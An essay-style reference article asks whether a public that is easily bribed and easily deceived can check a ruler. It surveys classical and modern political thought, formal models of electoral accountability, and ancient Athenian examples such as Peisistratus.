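# Can an Easily Pleased and Easily Deceived Public Check Concentrated Power?

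## The argument and who has made it

A popular check is any way ordinary people stop or remove a ruler who abuses power, such as voting him out, protesting or refusing to cooperate. Political writers have doubted since the fifth century BC that ordinary people can be relied on to do this. In their view, the public is too easily pleased and too easily deceived. It accepts food, money and entertainment from a man who is taking away its liberty, and it believes what he tells it. The Athenian philosopher Plato set out the fullest ancient version of this argument in the fourth century BC, and the American journalist Walter Lippmann set out a much-discussed modern version in the 1920s. Aristotle, Machiavelli, Rousseau and the philosopher John Dewey all replied in some way, mostly without denying that the people make mistakes.

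Much of this writing concerns the demagogue, a leader who gains power by flattering, frightening or misleading the people. The demagogue is part of a wider problem of accountability, which means that others can judge and punish those who hold power for how they use it. Most constitutions leave at least part of this judging and punishing to the public.

### The steps, and what a check needs

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

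1. People value a reward they can have now above a liberty whose loss they will feel only later, if at all.
2. They cannot reliably tell true political claims from false ones.
3. A ruler, or a man who wants to become one, can supply both the rewards and the falsehoods.
4. So the people will not resist him while he gathers power, and may well help him.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. People who like gifts may turn on the giver when the gifts stop, and people who believed a lie sometimes find out. Conversely, a public may know exactly what its ruler is doing, hate it, and still do nothing. For example, farmers in a hundred villages can all detest a tyrant but stay at home because his soldiers will crush whichever village rises first.

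A popular check therefore needs four conditions. People need information about what the ruler is doing. They need willingness, meaning they must care more about the abuse than about what he offers them. They need coordination, because most will act only if they expect enough others to act too. They also need leverage, which is something the ruler needs and they can withhold, such as votes, taxes, labour or obedience. This list is the reference's own summary, and none of the writers below presents it in this form. The four steps above concern only information and willingness.

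### Deceiving a crowd

The earliest text is a passing remark in Herodotus's *Histories* (5.97). In about 499 BC Aristagoras, ruler of the Greek city of Miletus, was looking for allies against Persia, and Cleomenes, a king of Sparta, sent him away. Aristagoras then told the Athenian assembly what he had told the Spartans about the wealth of Asia and the ease of beating soldiers who carried neither shield nor spear. The Athenians voted him twenty ships. Herodotus concludes that many people are easier to deceive than one, since Aristagoras had failed with Cleomenes and succeeded with thirty thousand Athenians.

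That general law rests on one king and one vote. The king's part in the story is also less flattering than the comparison suggests. Earlier, at 5.51, Aristagoras offers Cleomenes ten talents and keeps raising the offer, up to fifty, until the king's daughter, aged eight or nine, warns her father that the stranger will corrupt him. Cleomenes may have been harder to fool than the assembly, but he was also the only man in Sparta whom Aristagoras tried to bribe.

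Aristotle, Plato's pupil, gave the classic reply in the *Politics*. He argues in III.11 that many people, none of them outstanding, may judge better together than a few good men, because each contributes some share of sense and virtue, much as a dinner to which many contribute can be better than one that a single host pays for. He did not think this true of every crowd, and he concluded only that the many should elect officials and call them to account, without holding the highest offices themselves. In III.15 he adds that the many are harder to corrupt than the few, as a large body of water is harder to pollute than a small one, and that anger can ruin one man's judgement but is unlikely to mislead everybody at the same moment.

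The argument works best when people make mistakes separately, since separate mistakes tend to cancel out. But Aristagoras made one speech to the whole assembly. Pooling people's judgements helps much less when they have all heard the same falsehood from the same source, and Aristotle doesn't really answer this objection in these passages.

### Plato's ship, cook and tyrant

In Plato's *Republic* (488, Paul Shorey's translation, 1930), Socrates compares the city to a ship. The shipmaster is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard, but he is slightly deaf, his eyesight is poor and his knowledge of navigation is just as poor. The sailors fight over the helm, though none has learned to steer. They crowd round him begging for it, and kill or throw overboard any rivals he listens to instead. Eventually they drug him or make him drunk, take over the ship and eat its stores. They call a man a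 fine navigator if he is good at persuading or forcing the shipmaster to let them rule, and they call the true pilot a useless star-gazer. Most of the blame in the image lies with the sailors. Shorey's note identifies the shipmaster with the Athenian people. Friis Johansen reads him as a kind-hearted man who lacks insight and so falls prey to charlatans.

A second image, at 493, is harsher on the public. A keeper studies the moods of a powerful beast, learns which sounds soothe or enrage it, then calls whatever pleases it good and whatever annoys it bad. Plato aims this at the sophists, teachers who took fees and, in his view, taught the crowd its own opinions as wisdom. In this image, the public influences its leaders. A leader who gives the mob authority over himself has to supply what it likes, and in time he may no longer know anything else.

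Plato's *Gorgias* (W. R. M. Lamb's translation, 1925) uses a cook and a doctor to explain why the better adviser loses. At 464, Socrates says that flattery offers whatever is most pleasant for the moment, without regard for what is best. If a cook and a doctor had to compete before boys, or men as foolish as boys, over which of them understands food, he says, the doctor would starve. At 521, Socrates expects to be tried like a doctor before a jury of children, with a cook as prosecutor. The cook tells the children that the doctor cuts, burns and starves them and makes them drink bitter potions, while the cook gave them sweets. The doctor can only answer that he did it for their health, and the children shout him down. He is telling the truth but is still at a disadvantage, because his treatment hurts now and helps later.

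Aristotle says in *Politics* III.11 that the maker of a thing is not always its best judge. For example, the man who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook. This is a fair point about meals but a weaker one about medicine, where the patient cannot directly sense whether the treatment is working. Much of the later dispute is about whether misgovernment is more like a bad meal or a bad treatment.

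At 562-569 of the *Republic* Plato puts rewards and falsehoods together in an account of how a democracy becomes a tyranny. He divides the democratic city into three groups. Idle spendthrifts, whom he calls drones, make the speeches and run public business. The orderly and thrifty grow rich. The largest group, and the most powerful when it meets, consists of small farmers who mind their own affairs and seldom attend the assembly unless they get a share of the "honey". From there the account goes step by step:

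- The leaders take from the rich, keep the largest part and hand out the rest. When the rich defend themselves, the leaders accuse them of plotting against the people, who believe it. Socrates says that they do wrong through misapprehension and not of their own will (565).
- The people raise up one man as their protector. He has opponents killed on false charges, and hints at cancelling debts and dividing up land. Then he asks for a bodyguard, and they grant it, "fearing for him but unconcerned for themselves" (566).
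- In his first days he smiles at everyone, denies that he is a tyrant, frees debtors and distributes land (566).
- He keeps starting wars, so that the people need a leader and so that war taxes tie them to their daily work and leave them less able to plot. He removes anyone brave, wise or rich, and recruits guards from foreigners and freed slaves (567).
- When his other money runs out the people have to support him. They protest and order him to leave. He has already taken their weapons, and he beats them (568-569).

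By the end of this story the people know what the tyrant is and want him gone, but they fail because he has the arms and the guards. His wars and his killing of brave men (567) also make it harder for them to coordinate. So the later part of the most famous account of a gullible public describes people who do resist, but too late and without leverage.

It is unclear how well this account describes real cities. Plato has Socrates suggest that tyranny probably grows only out of democracy, which Shorey calls a slight exaggeration in his notes. Shorey also cites Aristotle (*Politics* 1305a), who wrote that popular leaders used to make themselves tyrants in this way but no longer did. Aristotle's explanation was that earlier popular leaders had also been generals, whereas those of his own day could speak well but had no experience of war.

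### Gifts and games

Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC who spent years in Rome, gave more weight to gifts than to lies, and he blamed a different group, chiefly the very rich, for starting the trouble. In *The Histories* 6.9 (Loeb translation, 1923), he writes that the founders of a democracy value equality because they remember oligarchy. Their grandchildren have always had equality and take it for granted. Some of them, especially the very rich, want to stand above the rest but cannot do so on merit, so they spend their fortunes tempting and corrupting the people. The people develop an appetite for gifts and a habit of receiving them. A bold leader whose poverty has kept him out of office then emerges, and the people follow him into massacre, banishment and plunder until they again find a master.

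Polybius names no city in this passage. He describes a cycle that he says every state goes through by nature, so the chapter is better evidence for what educated Greeks believed than for what happened to them. Donoso argues that Polybius's judgements on the regimes of ancient Greece reflect prejudices from an older literary tradition critical of democracy.

The best-known phrase for this argument, "bread and games", comes from *Satire 10* by Juvenal, a Roman satirist of the early second century AD (G. G. Ramsay's translation, 1918). In the poem, a crowd watches the body of Sejanus, the fallen minister of the emperor Tiberius, being dragged past on a hook. Juvenal remarks that the same crowd would have hailed Sejanus as emperor if his luck had held. He then writes that the people once bestowed military commands and consulships but now long for only two things, bread and games (lines 77-81).

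In Juvenal's account, the Romans lost the vote first and became indifferent afterward, though readers often take the passage to mean that they lost their freedom because of bread and games. The people stopped caring, he writes, "now that no one buys our votes", and A. S. Kline's version at Poetry in Translation likewise has the mob shedding its responsibility when it lost its votes and the bribes that came with them. Juvenal is not mourning a golden age, since the citizens had been selling those votes. The scene also shows a good deal of fear, so people may be cheering whatever they privately think. One speaker urges his friends to hurry and trample on Caesar's enemy, and to let their slaves see them do it so that nobody can inform against them.

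Étienne de La Boétie, a French judge and friend of Montaigne, argued that rulers use gifts and games to keep people obedient. He probably wrote *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* at 16 or 18, according to the French national library's entry on the work, though other editors prefer 1552 or 1553. It did not appear in full in French until 1576. His central example is Cyrus, the Persian king who captured Sardis, the chief city of the Lydians. When the city rebelled, Cyrus did not want to sack it or keep an army there, so he set up brothels, taverns and public games, told the inhabitants to enjoy them, and never had to draw his sword against the Lydians again.

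Herodotus tells an older version of the story (1.155), in which the advice to Cyrus begins with a ban on weapons. Without that detail, taverns alone seem to have pacified the people.

La Boétie treats Roman handouts of wheat, wine and coins similarly. The crowd shouted its thanks, he says, without seeing that the ruler was returning part of what he had taken from them. Yet he considers custom, rather than bribery, the first cause of servitude. One generation submits under force, but its children, who never had liberty to trade for handouts, have known nothing else and obey without regret.

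### Deceived, corrupted or out of practice

Niccolò Machiavelli, who had served the Florentine republic, accepted much of the pessimists' case in his *Discourses on Livy*, written in the 1510s. In I.53 he says that a people deceived by a false appearance of good often desires its own ruin, and that large hopes and bold promises move it easily. But he had already argued, in I.4 and I.5, that the quarrels between Rome's nobles and commoners had kept the city free, and that the commoners were the safer guardians of liberty because they mostly wanted not to be dominated, while the nobles wanted to dominate and had more hope of seizing power. In I.58 he finds peoples wiser and steadier than princes, provided that a people under law is compared with a prince under law. He adds that a good man can talk an unruly people round, whereas the only remedy for a bad prince is the sword. He acknowledges,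 however, that a tyrant may emerge from popular disorder.

His argument relies on what the people want and does not assume they know much. One objection is that wanting not to be dominated does little to protect people who cannot recognise domination when it comes with a gift.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau drew the line between the two failings more sharply. In *The Social Contract* (1762), at II.3, he writes that the people always want their own good but do not always see it, and that they are often deceived but never corrupted. If he is right, true information should do much to solve the problem, whereas on Polybius's view a public used to gifts would hear the truth and carry on as before. Rousseau did acknowledge bribery. At IV.1 he says that a man who sells his vote evades the general will in himself but does not extinguish it. The "people" whom nobody can corrupt are therefore an idealised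 body, since actual voters do sell their votes.

*Federalist* 63, which scholars usually attribute to James Madison, is one of the 1787-88 essays supporting the proposed United States Constitution. It lists passion, illicit advantage and the misrepresentations of interested men as reasons why a people may demand measures it will soon regret. Its remedy is a senate that can delay such measures until the public has had time to reconsider. This remedy depends on popular errors being brief, so it helps much less against a ruler who can keep the public misinformed for years.

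Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who had travelled through the United States, feared a slower danger, which he described in *Democracy in America* (volume 2, part 4, chapter 6, published in 1840). He imagines citizens who are equal, separate and busy with small private pleasures. A mild power manages their lives in detail, looks after their security and amusements, and keeps them in permanent childhood. They still vote, but they return to their dependence once they have chosen their masters. Nobody needs to lie for this to happen, and Tocqueville says he expects guardians more than tyrants. The citizens have lost practice in acting together, which is why he put such hope in associations, local self-government and newspapers. Of the texts discussed here, his has the most to do with coordination.

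### Lippmann and Dewey

Lippmann restated the problem for large industrial countries without much contempt for ordinary people. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he argues that the political world is too big for anyone to see at first hand, so people respond to pictures of it in their heads, assembled from stereotypes and thin news reports. In his view, more effort by citizens would not solve this, so he wanted independent bodies of experts to supply officials with organised facts. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), a gloomier book, he argues that the public cannot govern or form a view on most questions. It can only support those in office when things go well and the opposition when things go badly.

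That is a small role, but it is still a popular check. To perform it, voters need only a sense of whether matters are going well, not an opinion on tariffs.

Dewey accepted much of the diagnosis but rejected the reliance on experts. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) he observed that the man who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He argued that experts who lose touch with the public become a class with private interests, and then lack the knowledge that policy most needs. He proposed better inquiry and better public debate, so that people could work out which distant decisions were affecting them, but he left the practical arrangements rather vague.

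The shoe comparison fits some abuses better than others. A man who has lost his job knows it, though he may not know whether the minister or a foreign crisis was responsible. When a ruler packs a court or buys a newspaper, most people feel no effect for years. Lippmann's voter has the same difficulty, since things may seem to be going well all that time.

### Whether an elite would do better

Pessimists tend to conflate the claims that the public is ignorant, that it can be bought, and that an elite would do better. There is good reason to take the first two seriously, but they don't establish the third because they describe only the public. Pessimists would also have to show that the elite knows more about the issue being decided and is harder to tempt.

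The pessimists' own books make this difficult. At 6.7-8, before he reaches democracy, Polybius describes how the heirs of good kings turn to luxury and become tyrants, and the heirs of good aristocrats turn to greed and violence and become oligarchs. In his account, the rich then teach the people to expect gifts. Plato argues at 491-495 that the most gifted people turn out worse than others after a bad upbringing, and that flatterers gather round a gifted young man early because they want to use his future power. His rulers would be philosophers with special training that no existing upper class had received. A small group is also easier to bribe. A ruler with a million coins can offer a million citizens one coin each or a hundred officials ten thousand each.

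Elites have one clear advantage in that a few people who know each other can organise. In Polybius's account, the noblest and most courageous men begin the conspiracies against tyrants, and the people join once they have leaders. This is a reason to include such men in a popular check, but not to let them rule without one, which Polybius did not propose. He admired Sparta's mixed constitution, in which fear of the commons restrained the kings (6.10).

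### Why rulers need the many at all

The pessimistic argument doesn't explain why a ruler would spend so much on pleasing and misleading people who are so feeble. La Boétie asked how whole nations could suffer under a single man who has no power except what they give him. He credited the tyrant's hold to a chain of people who profit from it rather than to guards, since more Roman emperors had been killed by their own archers than saved by them. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder, six hundred profit under those six, six thousand hold posts under the six hundred, and so on until the chain includes millions. Almost as many people then gain from the tyranny, or think they do, as would gain from liberty.

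This is hard to reconcile with his account of taverns and games, because the men in the chain serve for pay, and some are paid very well, rather than because they are distracted or fooled. His remedy was for people to stop serving, but he says little about how they could all stop at once, even though an official who stops alone loses his post or his life.

David Hume made the same point more coolly in "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741). He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, because there are more of them, so rulers depend on opinion alone. By opinion he meant people's belief that the government serves their interest, and their beliefs about who has a right to power and to property. He applied this argument even to military despotisms. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead the mamelukes, the slave-soldiers who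 guarded him, through their opinions.

Hume's example leaves open how many people's opinion a ruler needs, and a sultan who has to satisfy only his guard can ignore everyone else. Plato's tyrant tries to reach that position by hiring foreigners, freeing slaves to serve as guards and disarming the citizens. He still has to pay the guards, and once the temple treasure and his victims' property are gone, the people have to provide the money (568).

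## What a public needs in order to check its rulers

Rulers who face elections need votes to stay in office. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have built small mathematical models of how much control this gives voters. The models mostly assume that politicians are self-interested, and many leave out campaign promises. They are about what voters must know and do to make good behavior serve a selfish ruler's interests, not about whether the public is wise.

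Accountability, as defined in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon 1999), also requires an understanding that the ruler must act on the public's behalf. In most models of electoral accountability, voters can only keep the incumbent or replace him. They can use this power for sanctioning, or punishing bad conduct so that incumbents have a reason to behave well. They can also use it for selection, or choosing the better candidate for the future.

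### Voting to punish

The economist Robert Barro worked out an early version of sanctioning in *The Control of Politicians* (1973). In his model, the officeholder earns a salary and also overpays the government's suppliers, who pass part of the money back to him, so he wants more public spending than the voters do. The voters set a ceiling on spending and throw out anyone who exceeds it. He can take all he can get this term and leave, or take less now and stay for another term. The best ceiling for the voters is the lowest one at which he still prefers to stay, because he would ignore anything lower and take all he can.

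Some misuse of power usually continues even when voters know exactly what an officeholder is doing. A higher salary strengthens voters' control because the officeholder has more to lose, while a longer gap between elections weakens it. In his last term, an officeholder has no reason to hold back unless his party can promise him a good appointment afterwards.

Suppose an incumbent can steal 100 this term and values re-election at 60. Voters will re-elect him if he steals no more than a limit, L, so he gets L + 60 by stealing exactly L.

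- If voters see every theft, he gets 100 by breaking the limit and then loses office. He respects it only if L + 60 is at least 100, so the lowest limit that works is 40. At a limit of 39 he would get 99 by obeying and 100 by ignoring the voters.
- If theft goes unnoticed half the time, breaking the limit brings him 100 plus half of 60, which is 130. L + 60 must now be at least 130, so the enforceable limit rises to 70.
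- If voters always notice, but a handout costing him 20 secures re-election anyway, breaking the limit brings him 100 - 20 + 60 = 140. The limit rises to 80.

The public's two failings also add up. If the ruler can wait to see whether anyone notices before paying for the handout, it costs him only 10 on average, and the limit rises to 90.

In the first two cases, voters gain control if office becomes more valuable to the incumbent. If he valued re-election at 100, he would steal nothing from voters who saw everything. In the handout case, the value of office makes no difference because he keeps the office either way, and the limit is 100 minus the size of the handout. If voters demanded 50 to forgive him, the limit would fall to 50. If they demanded 60, he would gain nothing by paying, and they would restrain him as well as voters who could not be bought. A public that accepts a small handout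 is therefore a weaker check than one that demands a large one.

Voters in this example can at least see the theft. In Ferejohn (1986), *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, they see only how well they are doing, which depends on the incumbent's effort multiplied by luck. The incumbent knows his luck before he decides how hard to work, but the voters don't see it. They set a standard of performance and re-elect him if he meets it. If the standard is too low, he does only enough to meet it, and if it is too high, he gives up for the rest of his term. In Ferejohn's simple case, where luck is equally likely to take any value from zero to one, the incumbent makes no effort half the time, even under the best standard the voters can set.

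Gieczewski and Li (2023) found a flaw in Ferejohn's analysis. His voters keep the same standard forever, but they would do better with one that becomes more lenient over time, which draws more effort from the politician early on. This correction changes which standard is best, but voters still can't see whether a bad year was the incumbent's fault.

*Democracy, Accountability, and Representation* (Przeworski, Stokes and Manin, 1999) gives a numerical example of that difficulty. A government gets slightly more than 1 from serving the voters and 3 from serving itself, and it values re-election at 2. When it serves the voters, they get 5 in good times and 3 in bad times. If voters insist on 5, the government cannot win re-election in bad times, so it serves itself and they get 1. If they settle for 3, the government can serve itself in good times, give them 3 and still win. If voters knew whether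 times were good or bad, they could demand 5 in good times and 3 in bad times, and the government would always do best by serving them.

A ruler can lie about why conditions are bad as well as how bad they are. He may be unable to hide that bread is expensive, because everyone buys it, but he can still persuade people that a foreign enemy or a bad harvest raised the price.

### Voting to choose

Sanctioning works on politicians who are all alike, but real politicians differ in honesty and ability, and voters who know this will use the past mainly as evidence about the future. They may vote out a thief because he is likely to steal again, whether or not they also want to deter others.

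Fearon's title contrasts two uses of the vote, selecting good leaders and punishing poor performance, which can conflict. Suppose voters have said they will tolerate the theft of up to 40, and an able incumbent steals 60. By election day the money is gone and the challenger looks incompetent, so voters would do better to keep the incumbent. He can foresee this, so their threat to remove him does little to deter him. The threat is also weak when voters prefer an abusive leader of their own party to the other party. In an extreme case described by Przeworski and colleagues, voters always believe the challenger will be better. No incumbent can then win re-election, so every incumbent takes all he can.

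But selection and sanctioning don't always conflict. Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2018) point out that they are fully compatible when some politicians are open to temptation and others aren't. Removing a politician who has stolen then punishes him and also improves the chance of getting one who won't steal.

Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, study politicians of this kind, some of whom always make an effort while others, the opportunists, shirk if they can. They find that voters can always get good results in the long run. In some conditions the opportunists never stop shirking entirely, and voters get those results by replacing them. This is encouraging for a country that can count on holding elections indefinitely, but less so for one where an opportunist may use his first term to make sure that nobody replaces him.

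### Ignorance and shared error

Voters have to learn something before they can punish or choose rulers. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the American economist Anthony Downs explained why many won't bother. Suppose electing the better candidate is worth $1,000 to a voter, and one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election. Working out who is better is then worth a tenth of a cent to that voter. Downs called staying uninformed for this reason rational ignorance. The same person may spend a weekend comparing used cars, because that choice decides which car he gets.

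The public is even less likely to check its rulers when each person loses only a little. Przeworski and colleagues describe a sugar subsidy that cost each person $5.75 a year and brought the industry $1.5 billion. Few voters would spend even an hour finding out about a loss that small. The 61 senators who supported a sugar price subsidy had received an average of $13,473 from the industry's political action committee, compared with $1,461 for the 35 who opposed it.

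One reply is that voters notice a large loss without doing any research, just as the wearer of Dewey's shoe knows that it pinches. Another is that opposition parties have good reason to tell voters about the government's misdeeds free of charge. But both checks are weak against a ruler who gathers power in small steps and has already silenced the opposition.

Ignorant voters may also do better together than apart. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered voters choosing between two options, one of them correct. If each voter is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that a majority of 101 voters is right is

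P = Σ C(101, k) p^k (1 - p)^(101 - k), summed from k = 51 to 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways of picking k voters out of 101. With p at 55%, barely better than tossing a coin, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters it is right more than 99% of the time. This result, the jury theorem, also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time and a majority of 1,001 less than once in a thousand.

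The theorem fails if voters make the same errors. Suppose everyone believes a single broadcaster, who is right 55% of the time. The majority is then right 55% of the time, whether there are 101 voters or ten million, because every vote repeats the broadcaster's judgement. The Athenians voted in much the same way after Aristagoras's speech.

A lie can change the result of a vote by convincing only a small share of voters. If a false story convinces 10% of voters, and the other 90% are still right 55% of the time, the average share of correct votes is 0.9 × 55%, or 49.5%. Among 101 voters, the majority will still be right nearly half the time. Among several million, it will almost certainly be wrong, because the share of correct votes varies less by chance in a larger electorate.

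A public can choose well despite a great deal of ignorance, provided that its mistakes don't all lean the same way. If 10% of voters know which of two options is better and the rest guess independently at random, 55% of votes will be correct on average, and the majority in a large electorate will almost always be right. Skilled demagogues prevent this by leading many voters to make the same mistake.

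Cato (2025), in *Rational Incompetence of Voters*, shows that sensible voters who are not ignorant can still be wrong more often than right if the signals they receive are asymmetric, even when nobody misleads them. In an invented example, a ruler is equally likely to be a thief or honest. If he is a thief, each voter has a 40% chance of coming across proof, and if he is honest, there is no proof to find. A voter who has seen no proof should think him probably honest, since the chance that he is a thief is then only 37.5%. But if he is a thief, about 60% of voters will see no proof and trust him, so a large electorate will almost certainly keep him. Cato argues that the same problem can affect experts, so it gives no reason to let them decide alone.

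### Getting people to act together

The voters in these examples all want the same thing. Once they want different things, a ruler can set them against one another, as Ferejohn shows. Suppose each voter judges the incumbent only by how much he personally receives, and the incumbent needs two votes out of three. If each voter demands 10, the incumbent pays two of them and leaves out the third. The third does better to ask for 9, whoever is then left out asks for 8, and the demands fall until all three ask for nothing. Ferejohn concludes that the incumbent is "entirely uncontrolled by the electorate". A challenger can't help the voters by promising more, because he would have the same reason to break his promise once in office.

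In this model, voters regain control if they all judge the government by how the whole country is doing. They must agree to ignore their own share, and the incumbent will keep tempting groups of them to break the agreement.

The American political scientist Barry Weingast found the same weakness outside elections. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. In its game, a ruler first decides whether to abuse one of two groups of citizens, both or neither. Each group then decides whether to challenge him or give way, without seeing the other's choice. If both challenge him, the abuse fails and he loses power. If only one does, the abuse goes ahead and that group is worse off than if it had given way.

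Suppose each group starts with 8, successful abuse takes 3 from its victim, and a challenge uses up 1 whether or not it works.

| What the groups do | Ruler abuses both | Ruler abuses only A |
|---|---|---|
| Both challenge | A 7, B 7 | A 7, B 7 |
| Only A challenges | A 4, B 5 | A 4, B 8 |
| Only B challenges | A 5, B 4 | A 5, B 7 |
| Neither challenges | A 5, B 5 | A 5, B 8 |

When the ruler abuses both groups, each does better to challenge if it expects the other to, with a payoff of 7 rather than 5. If it expects the other to stay at home, it does better to stay at home too, with a payoff of 5 rather than 4. Both outcomes are stable, so two countries with equally angry and well-informed citizens could end up with opposite results solely because their citizens expected different things of one another.

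When the ruler abuses only A, B does better to stay out whatever A does, because it then keeps 8 instead of 7. A knows this, so it gives way too and ends up with 5, and the ruler has taken 3 from A without deceiving anyone.

B may choose differently if the game continues. If it abandons A now, A will have no reason to help when the ruler turns on B. B loses 1 today by defending A, but would lose 3 later if it had no help, so it should defend A if it thinks the chance of being targeted later is more than one in three. The ruler can weaken this incentive by sharing what he took. If he gives B 1 of the 3 he took from A, B has 9 by staying out and 7 by helping, so it will help only if it thinks that chance is more than two in three. If he gives B 2, B won't help even if it is certain to be targeted once. The ruler then keeps 1 of the 3 and stays in office.

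If each group would reliably defend the other, the ruler has no reason to overstep, and neither group has to mount a challenge. Weingast calls this arrangement self-enforcing because officials respect the limits on their power out of self-interest.

To check a ruler together, the groups have to agree in advance on what counts as an abuse. One group may see the arrest of an editor as an attack on liberty while another sees it as ordinary policing. A constitution can settle some of these disputes by setting a limit that everybody recognises, such as two presidential terms. People who disagree about almost everything else can see that a president has begun a third term, and each can expect the others to see it too. Vague clauses about the public good are poor at settling such disputes.

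A written limit on a ruler, such as a term limit, protects people only if they expect one another to act when the ruler breaks it. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) observe in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that two decades of efforts to build the rule of law in poor and transition countries had largely failed.

Elections also help a ruler's opponents coordinate. Everyone knows the date, and each opponent can learn from the result how many others there are. If the ruler cancels the vote or announces an absurd count, he gives all of them the same reason to act on the same day. He is safer if he expands his power in small steps, each of which some people can excuse. He may also want a huge official majority even when he could win honestly, because it makes his opponents think they are alone.

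But a clear signal can't do much about B's other motive. A group that benefits from the abuse of its neighbours may know that the ruler has broken the constitution and still prefer to say nothing.

### When better-informed voters get worse results

*Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2014) shows that voters would sometimes get worse government if they knew more, because politicians change their behaviour in response to what voters know.

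The theft example shows one way this could happen. Suppose voters learn enough about both candidates' ability for it to decide half of all elections, however much the incumbent has stolen. Restraint then affects his chances only in the other half, so it is worth 30 to him instead of 60. The lowest limit on theft that voters can enforce rises from 40 to 70. Voters choose abler leaders but suffer more theft, so they could be better or worse off overall.

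Knowing what a government has done can also do harm if voters can't judge whether it was wise. Przeworski and colleagues describe a government that believes the popular policy is worse but adopts it to stay in office, because it doubts that good results from the alternative would change voters' minds.

This doesn't make ignorance safe. In the theft example, voters who get better at noticing theft always do better. But the result does mean that voters need the right kind of information, and that a civics campaign or a new source of news could have unintended effects.

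Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013), in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, raise a different difficulty. Voters in several countries have supported presidents who removed constitutional limits on their own power, which looks like the folly that Plato described. The model gives them a sensible motive. Checks reduce what a president can take for himself, and this makes him cheaper for a rich elite to bribe. A president who makes 10 from office may do a great deal for a bribe of 15, whereas one who already makes 50 has less use for the money. Poor voters might therefore let him take the extra 40 if that keeps him from selling out a programme of redistribution worth 60 to them. (These figures are only an illustration.)

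The model predicts that checks are less likely to emerge where the elite is well organised and inequality is high. Acemoglu and colleagues support this prediction with case studies of Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela and with survey data from Latin America. This evidence fits the model but doesn't prove that most voters reasoned as it assumes. Some may have believed false promises or simply liked the president.

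The bargain is also risky for voters who understand it. They accept a richer president because he will carry out redistribution, but without the checks they gave up, they may be unable to remove him if he stops.

### Those who watch on the public's behalf

Most of these models include only a politician and voters. Real voters also get much of their information and protection from people who watch the government for them, above all journalists, judges and opposition parties. Citizens therefore do not need to read the budget themselves if a reporter will read it and a rival party will complain loudly enough for the public to hear.

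Suppose that in the theft example reporters raise the chance of discovery from 50% to 90%. Breaking the limit now brings the incumbent 100 plus a tenth of 60, or 106, and the enforceable limit falls from 70 to 46. Voters have become a better check without studying anything. But if the incumbent could make sure that nobody reported the theft, he would get 160, so he should be willing to pay up to 54 to keep it quiet. This is why media capture is so attractive to an informational autocracy, a regime that holds elections but stays in power mainly by managing what people believe.

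Courts can add penalties that voters can't. If the incumbent always gets caught and a court then imposes a punishment that costs him 40, breaking the limit leaves him with 60. Re-election would give him the same 60 without stealing, so the limit can fall to zero. Fearon's summary mentions courts and other elected officials as possible further judges of a politician's conduct. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole 2004) compares decisions by referendum, by a politician who faces re-election and by a judge who doesn't. Because voters can't remove the judge, she can make unpopular rulings without losing her post, but they also can't punish her for bad ones.

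Parties are harder to classify. An opposition party exposes abuses, gives voters an alternative and can get its supporters to protest on the same day, so it helps with both information and coordination. The ruler's own party might restrain him to protect its reputation after he is gone, or defend him because its members owe him their jobs, as La Boétie's six thousand did.

The voters' leverage also depends on Barro's explicit assumption that the officeholder does not control how often elections take place, who may stand or how the vote is run. A ruler who gains that control can take the full 100 and keep his office, even if every voter knows about the theft and no handout would satisfy them.

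## Athens: a deceivable assembly and the rules that restrained it

In the fifth and fourth centuries BC, the citizens of Athens voted directly on war, law and the conduct of officials. Any citizen could attend the assembly, which by the late fourth century met forty times a year. A Council of five hundred, chosen by lot, prepared its agenda. Only adult men of citizen birth could vote, which excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners. Even so, few publics since have held as much direct power, and ancient writers recorded several occasions on which someone deceived the Athenians.

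### Peisistratus, the goddess and the farm loans

Peisistratus was a popular leader and successful general in the sixth century BC, before Athens became a democracy. The main account of him is in Aristotle's *The Athenian Constitution* (Frederic Kenyon's translation, Project Gutenberg, 2008), which many scholars credit to one of Aristotle's pupils. In this account, Peisistratus wounded himself, blamed his rivals and persuaded the people to vote him a bodyguard, which he used to seize the Acropolis, the city's citadel (14). Two rival parties then united to drive him out. When those parties quarrelled, one of their leaders, Megacles, offered Peisistratus his daughter in marriage and help to return.

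Herodotus (1.60) describes the return. The two men found a tall woman named Phye, dressed her in full armour and sent her into the city in a chariot. Heralds ran ahead, announcing that Athena herself was bringing Peisistratus back to her own acropolis. The townspeople took Phye for the goddess, worshipped her and welcomed him. Herodotus calls the plan exceptionally foolish and finds it strange that anyone tried it on the Athenians, who were reputed to be the cleverest of the Greeks.

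Perhaps nobody was fooled by the scene. *Lies, Misdirection, and Gaslighting*, a conference abstract on the Athenian tyranny, lists modern readings of it as a religious ritual, an imitation of pictures of Heracles with Athena at his side, or a victory procession. The marriage pact also explains much of Peisistratus's return to power, since he and Megacles led two of Athens's three parties. He left the country after refusing to treat Megacles's daughter as his wife, because he feared that the other two parties would combine against him (15). Even if the crowd had believed in the goddess, that belief did not keep him in power.

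Peisistratus came back about ten years later with mercenaries and foreign allies, and won a battle. He disarmed the people only after this victory. He called a parade, spoke too quietly for the crowd to hear, and drew everyone up to the entrance of the Acropolis while his men locked the weapons away.

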